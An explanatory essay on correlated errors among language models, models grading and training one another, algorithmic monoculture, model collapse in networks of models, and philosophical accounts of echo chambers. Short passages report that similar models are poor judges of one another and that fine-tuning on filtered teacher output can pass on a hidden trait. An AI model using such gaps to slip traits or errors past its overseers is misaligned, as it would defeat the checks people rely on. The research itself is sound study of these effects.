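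Even if the effect carries over to such tasks, the experiment does not show that the loop reinforces itself. It would do so only if the models' behaviour changed what people write about AI enough to affect the next model. Reports of harmful behaviour might instead lead developers to change their training methods, which would weaken the loop.

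## Do models that learn from each other make the same mistakes?

Developers often use one language model to teach, grade or back up another, which works best if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, three models each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. The majority is wrong on 10 percent of questions if the models' errors are identical, but on 2.8 percent if they are independent. The 2.8 percent is the sum of the questions that exactly two models get wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent) and those that all three get wrong (0.1³, or 0.1 percent).

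Most real cases probably lie between fully independent and fully shared errors. If half of each model's errors fall on the same questions and the rest are independent, the majority of three models is wrong on 5.8 percent of questions. Adding more models hardly helps. With eleven models, the majority is still wrong on about 5 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if all errors were independent. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. When all three models agree, they are wrong 5.8 percent of the time if half their errors are shared, compared with 0.14 percent if all their errors are independent.

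### How similar are the errors of language models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers counted only how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
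|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia will say Sydney, even if they have never discussed it with each other. So part of the difference comes from the questions.

Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. This agreement was also about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13 points higher on Helm when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

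Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent models that are each right on 80 percent of four-choice questions would agree on 65 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 75 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that $\kappa$ rose with accuracy.

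*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among each question's nine wrong answers, about 23 percent would have picked the most common one. The actual share varied widely, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

Forecasting results are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Cautious forecasters are therefore all too low when an event happens and too high when it does not, which tends to make their errors correlate.

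This alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose two forecasters work without influencing each other. Each gives an average probability of 70 percent to events that happen and 30 percent to events that do not, with independent variation of about 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.69.

### Why do models share errors?

Models could become more alike because they all converge on correct answers. This cannot directly explain why they agree on wrong answers, but a faulty answer key can make shared correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, and two models each truly err on 2 percent of questions, independently. Both models will usually answer the 20 faulty questions correctly and be marked wrong. They share hardly any real errors, but when both are marked wrong, they have nearly always given the same answer.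 This affects accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

Overlapping training data are another likely cause of shared mistakes, since developers of large models all draw on the public web. Every model can learn a misconception that appears on thousands of pages, even if no model learns from another.

Models also learn from each other's output. Orca's developers fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3 relies heavily on synthetic data from larger models (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*). Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer to reduce the effect of such copying, but this does not exclude copying between companies.

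They also ran preliminary tests of possible causes. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. Using a different network design did not seem to be enough to make errors more diverse. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, possibly because developers tune models on similar synthetic data or reward similar answers.

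One pair of models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Overlapping web data alone is unlikely to explain such close agreement, but the cause can't be determined from this figure. To separate the possible causes, researchers could train matched models on the same web text, with and without each other's outputs.

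Models may also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that their responses to open-ended requests are strikingly similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of the evidence. The best-known example was the finding that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters, but several analyses of the same responses contradicted this. The original study also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which was too easy a test because any two answers to one prompt will have something in common. Under a stricter comparison the effect was smaller but still present, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

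Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

### What happens when similar models grade and teach each other?

A model that shares another model's misconceptions is a poor judge of that model's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models with errors similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

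Models may also learn less from each other when they are similar. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller models that specialised in the task. Over 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above their teachers' 79.2 percent. The larger models improved more on tasks where their errors differed more from the teacher's. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving the cause would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

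A student can also pick up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Xie and Hu describe an experiment on this effect, called subliminal learning. The researchers gave a language model a preference for owls by fine-tuning or prompting it. They used this teacher to generate data unrelated to owls, removed incorrectly formatted examples, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The student also preferred owls. The effect occurred with computer code, written reasoning and images, but not when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

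A simple linear model suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from changing those weights by $\Delta$. If the student takes a small training step to match the teacher's output on an input $x$, its weights change by

$$\eta\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and $\Delta$ is $\eta(\Delta\cdot x)^2$, which is never negative. Every such step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it was, whatever the input is about. Large networks are not linear, and two networks with different starting weights may store the same trait in different ways. Copying unrelated output then gives the student no consistent push towards the trait.

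If this happens in commercial training, filtering by topic would not prevent it. Developers could remove every mention of goblins from a model's output and still pass on the habit of mentioning them by training a copy of the same starting model on the rest. Using a teacher built from a different starting model would probably prevent this, but the student could still learn the teacher's visible mistakes. Xie and Hu note that researchers have not yet established whether such traits persist over several generations.

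### Can a more accurate algorithm make decisions worse?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's previous method.

In a simplified example, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same large pool, which has one outstanding applicant. Each human reviewer ranks this person first half the time, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. An algorithm ranks the person first 60 percent of the time and second 12 percent of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table leaves out the small chance that different reviewers pick the same ordinary applicant.

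| Method | Chance that each firm hires the outstanding applicant | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use human reviewers | 37.5% each | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other a human reviewer | 45% with the algorithm, 35% with the reviewer | 80% |
| Both use the algorithm | 36% each | 72% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, the outstanding applicant is less likely to get a job than if both had used human reviewers, because the second firm does not get an independent opinion when the algorithm overlooks this person.

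The result depends on the assumptions. An algorithm that ranked the best applicant first 80 percent of the time would beat two human reviewers even if both firms used it. Human reviewers also have less of an advantage if they share prejudices.

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas in simulated job markets, using real résumés and job descriptions. Among the markets that used language models, the highest-rated applicants were least likely to find jobs when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. They were most likely to find jobs when firms used the latest models from several companies. Those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

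When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, even though each firm used a different language model. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

Monoculture can also benefit the people firms do hire. In the simulation, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting.

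These studies consider a single round of hiring. If every firm rejects the same person, no firm learns how well that person would have done the job. A bank that refuses loans can have a similar gap in its data, but here the gap extends to the whole market.

### Does a variety of models slow the decline?

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models training on their combined output decline more slowly than one model training on its own output. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text into equal, non-overlapping parts and fine-tuned 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model (OPT-125M or GPT-2), one on each part. Each model then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the models for the next round of training. They repeated the process for ten rounds.

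At first, a single model trained on all the text did best, because models in a group each had less text to learn from. Its perplexity on real text then rose quickly. With 16 models, perplexity started high but fell. By average perplexity over all rounds so far, the single model was best for up to three rounds with OPT-125M and two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, four models were best. The best number of models kept rising when the researchers extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds. With larger OPT and GPT-2 models, the best number after ten rounds was 16.

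Part of this benefit may have little to do with diversity. In the 16-model setup, each model trained on only a sixteenth of the pooled text per round, so it had less opportunity to learn from bad data. Hodel and West acknowledge this but also propose that text from a different model can teach a model something its own output cannot. Another of their experiments supports this idea more directly. When two models trained on the same amount of data, OPT-125M did better with GPT-2 as its partner than with another copy of itself.

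Replacing a tenth of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most, which reduced the advantage of having several. The best number of models hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show how much variety would help large commercial models, which train on far more real data.

The number of models can also overstate the variety. Hodel and West measure diversity by the effective number of models,

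$$D=\exp\left(-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i\right),$$

where $w_i$ is each model's share. Four models with equal shares count as four. If one has 85 percent and the others 5 percent each, they count as only 1.8.

### Which networks of models avoid decline?

Whether models in a network collapse depends on which models learn from which. Collapse here means that a model's error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* proves that a model avoids collapse if none of its data come, even indirectly, from a group of models without a stable source. A stable source is either real data or a model that is never retrained.

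A model can collapse even if most of its training data are real. In one example, three models learn only from one another, while a fourth trains on real data and the output of one of the three. The fourth model also collapses, because the group it learns from keeps drifting.

A single new connection can have the same effect. If five models learn from one another in a hierarchy and nobody retrains the first, none of them collapses. But if the first starts learning from the second, the two form a closed loop with no stable source, and all five collapse, including one that also trains on real data.

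This theorem describes the long run, and the collapse can be very slow. In the earlier rent example, a model trained only on its own output gained 0.1 in squared error per generation. If a second model took 20 percent of its data from the first, the imported error would reach 0.1 after about 25 generations. At 1 percent, it would take about 10,000 generations.

The theorem assumes that all models have the same learning target. Wei and colleagues allow each model to have its own real data, and ask whether a small disturbance dies out as the models retrain. They give each connection between models a factor for how much it shrinks or amplifies a disturbance. If two models train on each other with factors of 0.8 and 1.1, a disturbance returns at 88 percent of its original size and fades. With factors of 0.8 and 1.5, it returns at 120 percent, and their theory no longer guarantees stability. Developers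 can reduce these factors by using less synthetic data.

A stable network can still shrink the differences between its models. Suppose a Norwegian model learns from local data that people eat dinner at 5 pm on average, and a Greek model learns that they eat at 9 pm. Each model then repeatedly retrains on an equal mix of its own real data and the other's output. The models settle at 6:20 pm and 7:40 pm. The four-hour difference has shrunk to 80 minutes, and both models are wrong about their own country even though they still train on accurate local data.

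Wei and colleagues prove a general limit on how much diversity survives among models that learn from each other. This complicates the case for pooling output from many models, because the exchange can reduce the differences that make pooling useful. Models that serve different communities need enough local data to preserve those differences.

### When people rely on the same source

Andrew Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025) considers a similar loss of variety among people. In his model, people in a community choose between traditional ways of finding things out and a cheaper AI-assisted method that favours the most typical knowledge. Unlike language models, which train on whatever data developers give them, people can choose to look for rare knowledge if they think it is worth the extra cost.

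For example, suppose 100 farmers each look up one plant remedy a year in old books, and 5 percent of these searches lead to one of 20 rare remedies. The chance that nobody looks up a given rare remedy in ten years is about 8 percent. If 90 of the farmers switch to a chatbot that suggests only common remedies, the chance rises to 78 percent. The books still contain the remedy, but people may no longer know to look for it.

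Whether this happens depends on how well people can judge the value of what they are missing. A farmer has a reason to go back to the books when no common remedy cures a crop's disease. But if the crop is doing reasonably well, the farmer may never learn that a better remedy exists, and the next generation will have even fewer people to learn it from.

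## How do philosophers explain insulated belief, and what part does group membership play?

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that people often confuse epistemic bubbles with echo chambers. A farmer who has never heard of a rare plant remedy is in an epistemic bubble, and may try the remedy as soon as a neighbour mentions it. Another farmer, who thinks that everyone who recommends it is a fraud, may be in an echo chamber and will probably ignore the neighbour. The two farmers need different kinds of help.

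### Missing sources and distrusted sources

In an epistemic bubble, relevant sources are missing. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics, who are intelligent and reliable. They keep him informed about opera and ballet, but he misses new developments in rap and his country's slide into fascism. A bubble can form without anyone intending it, because people choose friends they like and then rely on them for news.

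A bubble can also make people overconfident. Someone who chooses friends because they favour the Paleo diet should not be impressed that all of them recommend it, since they were chosen for that view.

An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another unusually strongly and regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. To belong, a person must agree with some core beliefs, which include reasons for this difference in trust. For example, the followers of a health guru may all have to believe that doctors hide cheap cures to protect their income. This belief identifies members and gives them a reason to ignore doctors.

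Nguyen builds on a 2008 study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. They found that Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media, gave his listeners a vocabulary of their own, and explained away opposing views in ways that made anyone who held them seem untrustworthy. Nguyen thinks echo chambers also form around subjects such as vaccines, diets, child-rearing and some academic specialities.

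Hearing the missing information can burst an epistemic bubble, because people in it have no particular reason to distrust the source. In an echo chamber, the same information may strengthen the belief it contradicts. If a guru has predicted that doctors will attack a cure, each attack makes the guru look more reliable. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism.

His real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other believers on an online forum decided he was a paid actor and took this as further evidence of the conspiracy.

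Several studies have found that Americans on the left and right visit many of the same news sites. Nguyen accepts this as evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, which depend on whom people trust rather than what they see. This is fair, but it also means such studies cannot confirm his account. His evidence comes mainly from Jamieson and Cappella's work and from individual cases, so it does not show how common echo chambers are.

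### How can someone reason well and still go wrong?

Nguyen describes a teenager whose parents, teachers and family friends all belong to an echo chamber. As a child, she could reasonably trust them. When she later encounters outside sources, she investigates them, checks them against what she already believes, and puts more trust in theories that make correct predictions. These are good habits, but each check relies on beliefs that came from the echo chamber, so she becomes more confident in its errors.

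Other philosophers hold the individual more responsible. Quassim Cassam describes a fictional conspiracy theorist, Oliver, whose beliefs result from faults such as gullibility and prejudice. Nguyen agrees that such faults can lead people into echo chambers. He also blames people who never bother to look beyond Facebook and so stay in bubbles. But he argues that the teenager may have done nothing wrong.

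Her problem is the order in which she received the evidence. According to a principle Nguyen takes from Thomas Kelly, this order should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. If she had first learned from a wide range of sources, she would probably have found the echo chamber's claims suspicious.

Nguyen's solution is a "social epistemic reboot". The teenager would suspend all her background beliefs, including her beliefs about whom to trust, and start again by giving every source the same initial trust. Reconsidering one belief at a time would not work, because she would judge each one by the beliefs she still held. Descartes also proposed starting again, but he wanted to accept only what was certain. Nguyen allows people to rely on what others tell them, since nobody can check everything alone.

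The teenager has no obvious reason to attempt a reboot, because her beliefs fit together and explain what outsiders say. Nguyen gives the example of Derek Black, who did escape. Black's neo-Nazi father raised him to lead the movement. At college, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, invited Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. Nguyen concludes that repairing trust is more promising than presenting facts, but one case is not enough to tell how often this works, and he leaves open how to build such trust reliably.

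### How a warning can weaken later evidence

In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) examines a move that is common in echo chambers but requires only a speaker and a listener. The speaker makes a claim and warns that others will say the opposite, implying that their evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. Begby argues that a listener who is justified in believing the claim is also justified in trusting the speaker's view of the evidence, including the warning.

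Suppose a friend tells Maria that a supplement relieves joint pain, and Maria becomes 80 percent confident that it works. Her doctor then says that it does not. Let $W$ mean that the supplement works and $D$ that the doctor rejects it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

$$P(W\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(D\mid W)\,P(W)+P(D\mid \text{not }W)\,P(\text{not }W)}.$$

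If Maria thinks the doctor would reject 90 percent of useless supplements and 30 percent of useful ones, her confidence falls to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}\approx 57\text{ percent}.$$

Suppose the friend had warned her that doctors reject nearly all supplements, whether or not they work. If Maria believes this, she expects the doctor to reject 90 percent of the supplements that work and 90 percent of those that don't. Both probabilities in the formula are then 0.9, so the doctor's statement leaves her confidence at 80 percent.

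A different warning can make the doctor's statement count in favour of the supplement, which is the disagreement-reinforcement that Nguyen describes. If Maria believes that doctors reject 90 percent of useful supplements, because these threaten their income, but only 60 percent of useless ones, the doctor's rejection raises her confidence in the supplement to 86 percent.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, objects that a warning is itself evidence of disagreement. If the friend merely makes a reliable prediction that the doctor will reject the supplement, Maria should lower her confidence to 57 percent immediately. Her confidence then stays there when the doctor speaks, so the warning affects only when she adjusts for the disagreement. Butzer gives the example of a stranger who says that it is 2 pm but that other people may say it is 4 pm. Most of us would trust this stranger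 less than one who just told us the time.

Kelly describes a related problem in which two equally good experts each warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one a person meets first. Kelly argues that the coin toss should not determine what that person believes. Begby agrees, but argues that a warning can work when the listener has good reason to trust the first speaker and knows nothing about the second. Butzer replies that even then the listener should take the disagreement into account as soon as she hears of it.

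In the calculation, Maria's confidence stays at 80 percent only if she accepts that the doctor would reject the supplement whether or not it worked. Butzer's objection succeeds against a warning that only predicts disagreement, but he deliberately leaves aside warnings that discredit the other speaker, which matter most in echo chambers. Whether Maria should believe such a warning depends on why she trusts her friend's judgement of doctors.

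Warnings of this kind can also protect people from error. A nurse who tells new parents that they will find false claims about vaccines online uses the same technique. Begby describes it as useful for guiding people who cannot assess complicated evidence alone. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, he argues more generally that disagreement between groups can grow even when the individuals in them are rational.

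### When beliefs are part of an identity

On some accounts, group identity is the main cause of insulated belief. Nguyen discusses the cultural cognition thesis of Dan Kahan and Donald Braman, which holds that people's cultural values come before their factual beliefs and determine which evidence they take seriously. Kahan also uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for the tendency to judge evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a valued group.

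Suppose a rancher lives in a town where people regard concern about climate change as disloyal. His own opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but he could lose friends by changing it. He therefore has a motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to find fault with the evidence. This explanation applies only if the group matters to him and treats a factual question as a test of loyalty.

In Nguyen's explanation, the teenager may lack that motive and care only about the truth, but still go wrong because she trusts the wrong people. Nguyen criticises Kahan and Braman for focusing on how individuals reason and paying little attention to the social structure around them, but the two accounts are compatible. Jamieson and Cappella suggest that people enter echo chambers partly for a sense of belonging, so some people may join because of identity and stay because of misplaced trust.

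Group identity explains disagreements less convincingly when they have nothing to do with loyalty. The online essay *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* points out that tribalism cannot explain why people's views line up on narrow technical questions that no group treats as a sign of membership.

### When researchers agree too soon

In Kevin Zollman's 2007 model of scientific communities, researchers choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a random credence, or degree of confidence, that the new treatment is better. The model has no hostile groups. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) explain it in *Scientific Polarization* before adding distrust to it.

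In each round, researchers with a credence above 50 percent try the new treatment on a fixed number of patients. The others use the familiar one and learn nothing from it, because they already know how often it works. Researchers share their results with their contacts, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. If all the credences fall below 50 percent, nobody tests the new treatment again, so the community can never discover a mistake.

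For example, suppose the new treatment works 60 percent of the time, but researchers know only that its success rate is either 60 or 40 percent. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A researcher who treats ten patients has about a 5 percent chance of seeing three or fewer successes. Exactly three successes would lower a researcher's credence that the new treatment is better from 80 to 44 percent.

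If everyone sees this unlucky result and the other results that round are evenly balanced, everyone with a credence of 80 percent or less gives up the better treatment for good. If only two colleagues see it, others continue testing, and their results will probably correct the mistake. Zollman found that well-connected communities can be less likely to reach the truth because they settle on an answer before testing the alternatives enough.

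Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that less communication helped only in a limited range of cases, mainly where the treatments are hard to tell apart. A researcher with few contacts also learns less from other people's successes.

### When researchers distrust those who disagree

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, every researcher sees every result but discounts those from colleagues with different beliefs. Such discounting is often sensible in real life. If someone believes something that seems clearly false, it is reasonable to wonder how carefully they collect data.

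Let $H$ be the claim that the new treatment is better and $E$ a result that a colleague reports. A researcher who is not sure that the report is accurate updates by Jeffrey's rule, an extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence:

$$P_f(H)=P_i(H\mid E)\,P_f(E)+P_i(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P_f(\text{not }E).$$

The subscripts $i$ and $f$ stand for initial and final probabilities. If $d$ is the difference between the two researchers' credences and $m$ is the strength of their mistrust, the researcher gives the report a probability of

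$$P_f(E)=1-\min(1,\,dm)\,\big(1-P_i(E)\big).$$

The researcher fully believes the report when $d$ is zero, and the report has no effect once $dm$ reaches 1. So with $m=2$, researchers ignore anyone whose credence differs from theirs by at least 50 percentage points.

In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, one researcher starts with a credence of 60 percent and another with 30 percent. The first tries the new treatment ten times, and it works seven times. Both become more confident, but the first researcher's credence rises to 88 percent and the second's only to 45 percent, so the gap widens from 30 to 43 points.

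If the sceptic had started at 20 percent, the same result could have stopped her from learning more about the new treatment. With full trust, her credence would have risen to 56 percent and she would have begun testing the new treatment herself. With $m=2$, it would have risen only to 27 percent, leaving a gap of 61 points between her and her colleague. She would then have ignored her colleague and kept using the familiar treatment, whose results cannot change her mind. Her credence could have changed again only if her colleague had become less confident or someone with views closer to hers had shared results.

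O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 researchers, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. Without mistrust, every community eventually agreed, usually on the truth. Across all the settings they tested, communities agreed on the truth in 40 percent of runs, agreed on the falsehood in 10 percent, and reached a stable split in 50 percent. These percentages depend heavily on the chosen settings, and a run counted as split even if only one researcher permanently dissented.

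More importantly, stronger mistrust left more researchers with the false belief, even though they all reported honest data and wanted the same thing. This effect was usually larger when researchers treated distrusted reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion. But the model has no dishonest researchers, so it leaves out the situations where distrust is most useful. O'Connor and Weatherall note that tobacco companies once funded misleading research, which scientists needed to discount.

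They compare the model with a dispute about whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each side distrusts the other's evidence. The model shows that such a split could arise without bad motives, but not that this one did. If mistrust is part of the cause, a review by neutral researchers might help, because their views would be closer to each side's than the two sides' views are to each other.

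Even this kind of distrust may not be necessary. *The preference for belief, issue polarization, and echo chambers* (Baumgaertner and Justwan, 2022) shows that a network model can produce polarization with little or no exclusion of other people's views.

The table sorts these accounts by what they require. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, the process produces opposing groups, whereas an identity-based account requires a group from the start.

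| Account | Why contrary evidence has little effect | Needs a shared identity? | Needs members and outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-protective cognition (Kahan) | Accepting it could threaten a person's standing | Yes | Yes |
| Echo chamber (Nguyen; Jamieson and Cappella) | Members distrust outsiders | No | Yes |
| Epistemic bubble (Nguyen) | It never arrives | No | No |
| Evidential preemption (Begby) | A trusted speaker has discredited it in advance | No | No |
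| Mistrust based on belief (O’Connor and Weatherall) | People discount results from those who disagree | No | No |
| Early agreement (Zollman) | Nobody collects it any more | No | No |

### Are echo chambers always bad?

Nguyen presents echo chambers as harmful structures, but Jennifer Lackey argues that the structure is neutral and that people should worry about its content. A community that repeats accurate medical advice and dismisses quacks may leave its members better informed than one that listens to everyone.

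Christopher Ranalli and Finlay Malcom reply that echo chambers are harmful even when their members believe the truth. Someone who never engages with serious objections has fewer chances to improve their reasons for a belief. For example, a patient may be right to trust vaccines but unable to answer a neighbour's doubts.

In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham go further than Lackey and argue that people need echo chambers. They identify four features in existing definitions: a social or epistemic group, a shared core belief, repetition of that belief, and manipulation of trust. They claim to find all four in a university chemistry department, a local LGBT group and the customers of a corner shop.

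The customers, for instance, share the belief that money buys goods and reinforce it whenever they pay. If a man says that money isn't real and everything should be free, they laugh at him and trust him less. Carey and Ventham argue that people have to dismiss some challenges, because a chemist who had to defend the foundations of chemistry before every experiment would never finish one. They cite a 1944 American sabotage manual that advised agents to disrupt organisations by reopening decisions already made.

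But the corner shop does not seem to meet Nguyen's definition. Its customers distrust one man because of what he said, but would believe a stranger who told them that the road was closed. Their beliefs about money give them no reason to distrust non-customers in general. The chemistry department is also a doubtful example, because chemists regularly rely on physicists and engineers.

The LGBT group is a stronger example. Its members may reasonably distrust people hostile to their equality, and Nguyen says he discredits supporters of conversion therapy on any social or moral topic. He also admits that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. A resistance group could therefore have the structure of an echo chamber and still be right about whom to trust.

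Nguyen answers that echo chambers misuse ordinary trust by discrediting outsiders for being outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are. This distinguishes the resistance group from the guru's followers, but only for someone who can judge whether the outsiders deserve distrust. No one can judge that from the structure alone, which supports part of Lackey's objection.

Carey and Ventham would rather drop the term and ask directly when trust is justified and how much diversity of opinion people need. They concede that a neutral definition could still help someone trying to break up such a group. Nguyen sees much of the distinction's value in this use, since giving the guru's followers more medical leaflets could make them distrust doctors more.

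## Do these explanations apply to models that belong to no group?

A language model has no friends or social standing to lose, so explanations of insulated belief that depend on group identity do not apply to it directly. Nguyen's accounts of epistemic bubbles and echo chambers could still apply, because a bubble requires only missing sources and an echo chamber requires only distrust of outsiders. Whether either applies to a model depends on what its training data leave out and whether it learns more from some sources than others.

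### Comparing model collapse with echo chambers

*Breaking ChatGPT to fix Echo Chambers?* (2024), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog by the philosopher John Basl and the student Omri Leshem, compares echo chambers with model collapse. In model collapse, models trained on earlier models' output get worse over the generations and may end up producing nonsense. Basl and Leshem suggest that in both cases, bad information damages the standards a person or model uses to handle later information.

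Their example is a man from Boston who thinks Dunkin' Donuts is the world's most popular coffee chain and treats contrary figures as evidence that Starbucks supporters want to destroy it. He could come to think this way without anyone indoctrinating him, if he is so certain of his belief that he reinterprets everything else to fit it.

Basl and Leshem think training resembles this search for coherence, because a learning program treats its data as true, including any mistakes an earlier model made.

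Basl and Leshem draw two tentative lessons for people. Nguyen considers bubbles fragile because the missing information can burst them, but Basl and Leshem suggest that some may be "ephemeral rather than fragile". Living with unrepresentative information may damage a person's standards, so that the bubble soon becomes something information alone can't fix. They also suggest that Nguyen's idea of a social epistemic reboot would gain support if developers can repair a collapsed model only by retraining it from scratch.

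Basl and Leshem deny that collapsed models are in echo chambers or that people are just language models. They offer the comparison as a source of hypotheses that still needs testing, and say the damage probably takes different forms in people and models. People in echo chambers discount contrary evidence, which a collapsed model need not do.

The comparison also blurs the difference between what a model has learned and how it learns. A counting model that has forgotten "hail" gives it a probability of zero, but its counting rule still works, so one training set with the right share of hail would correct the mistake completely.

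This difference is less clear in a large language model, because the way it responds to a prompt is also learned. In the experiment by Keisha and colleagues, the models lost facts first and later stopped following instructions. The later stage fits Basl and Leshem's description better, because the models had become worse at using new information.

### Can missing data repair a collapsed model?

A training set that lacks rare items resembles a bubble, and fresh text can limit the loss. In Le's experiment with simple word-prediction models and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, 20 percent of the original rare words remained in the training text after 12 generations without fresh text. When a tenth of each training set was fresh human text, 49 percent remained, and when half was, 86 percent remained.

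This shows that fresh text can prevent loss, but a bubble is fragile only if new information can also repair it. Le's theory gives some idea of how fast repair could be. Let $q_t$ be the share of rare words present in generation $t$, $\phi$ the share that fresh text supplies, and $\sigma$ the chance that copying preserves a word that the fresh text lacks. If the world doesn't change, then

$$q_{t+1}=\phi+(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,q_t.$$

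With 30 percent fresh text, Le found that $\phi$ was 0.40 and that 75 percent of the rare words remained in the last generation, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.78. According to the formula, a loop that had lost every rare word would recover 40 percent of them after one generation, 59 percent after two and 67 percent after three. Earlier damage does not slow the recovery, as expected of a bubble.

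The formula assumes that earlier generations influence each model only through their text. Networks that inherit their predecessors' weights could be harder to repair, because the weights can also preserve outdated facts. Jangjoo and colleagues proved that a single outside data point can prevent collapse in simple models, but this does not show how hard it is to repair networks with inherited weights.

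Researchers could test the "ephemeral" idea directly by taking models from successive generations of a loop, training each one further on the same real text, and measuring how much text it needs to match a model that was never in the loop. If later generations needed much more text, the loop would have damaged their ability to learn as well as their knowledge.

There is already some evidence that retraining a model from scratch is not enough to reboot it. Alemohammad and colleagues trained every generation of their image models from scratch, but the images still got worse because the damage was in the data. Nguyen's reboot also depends on hearing new sources, and the equivalent for a model is a better training set.

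### Can a model learn to distrust a source?

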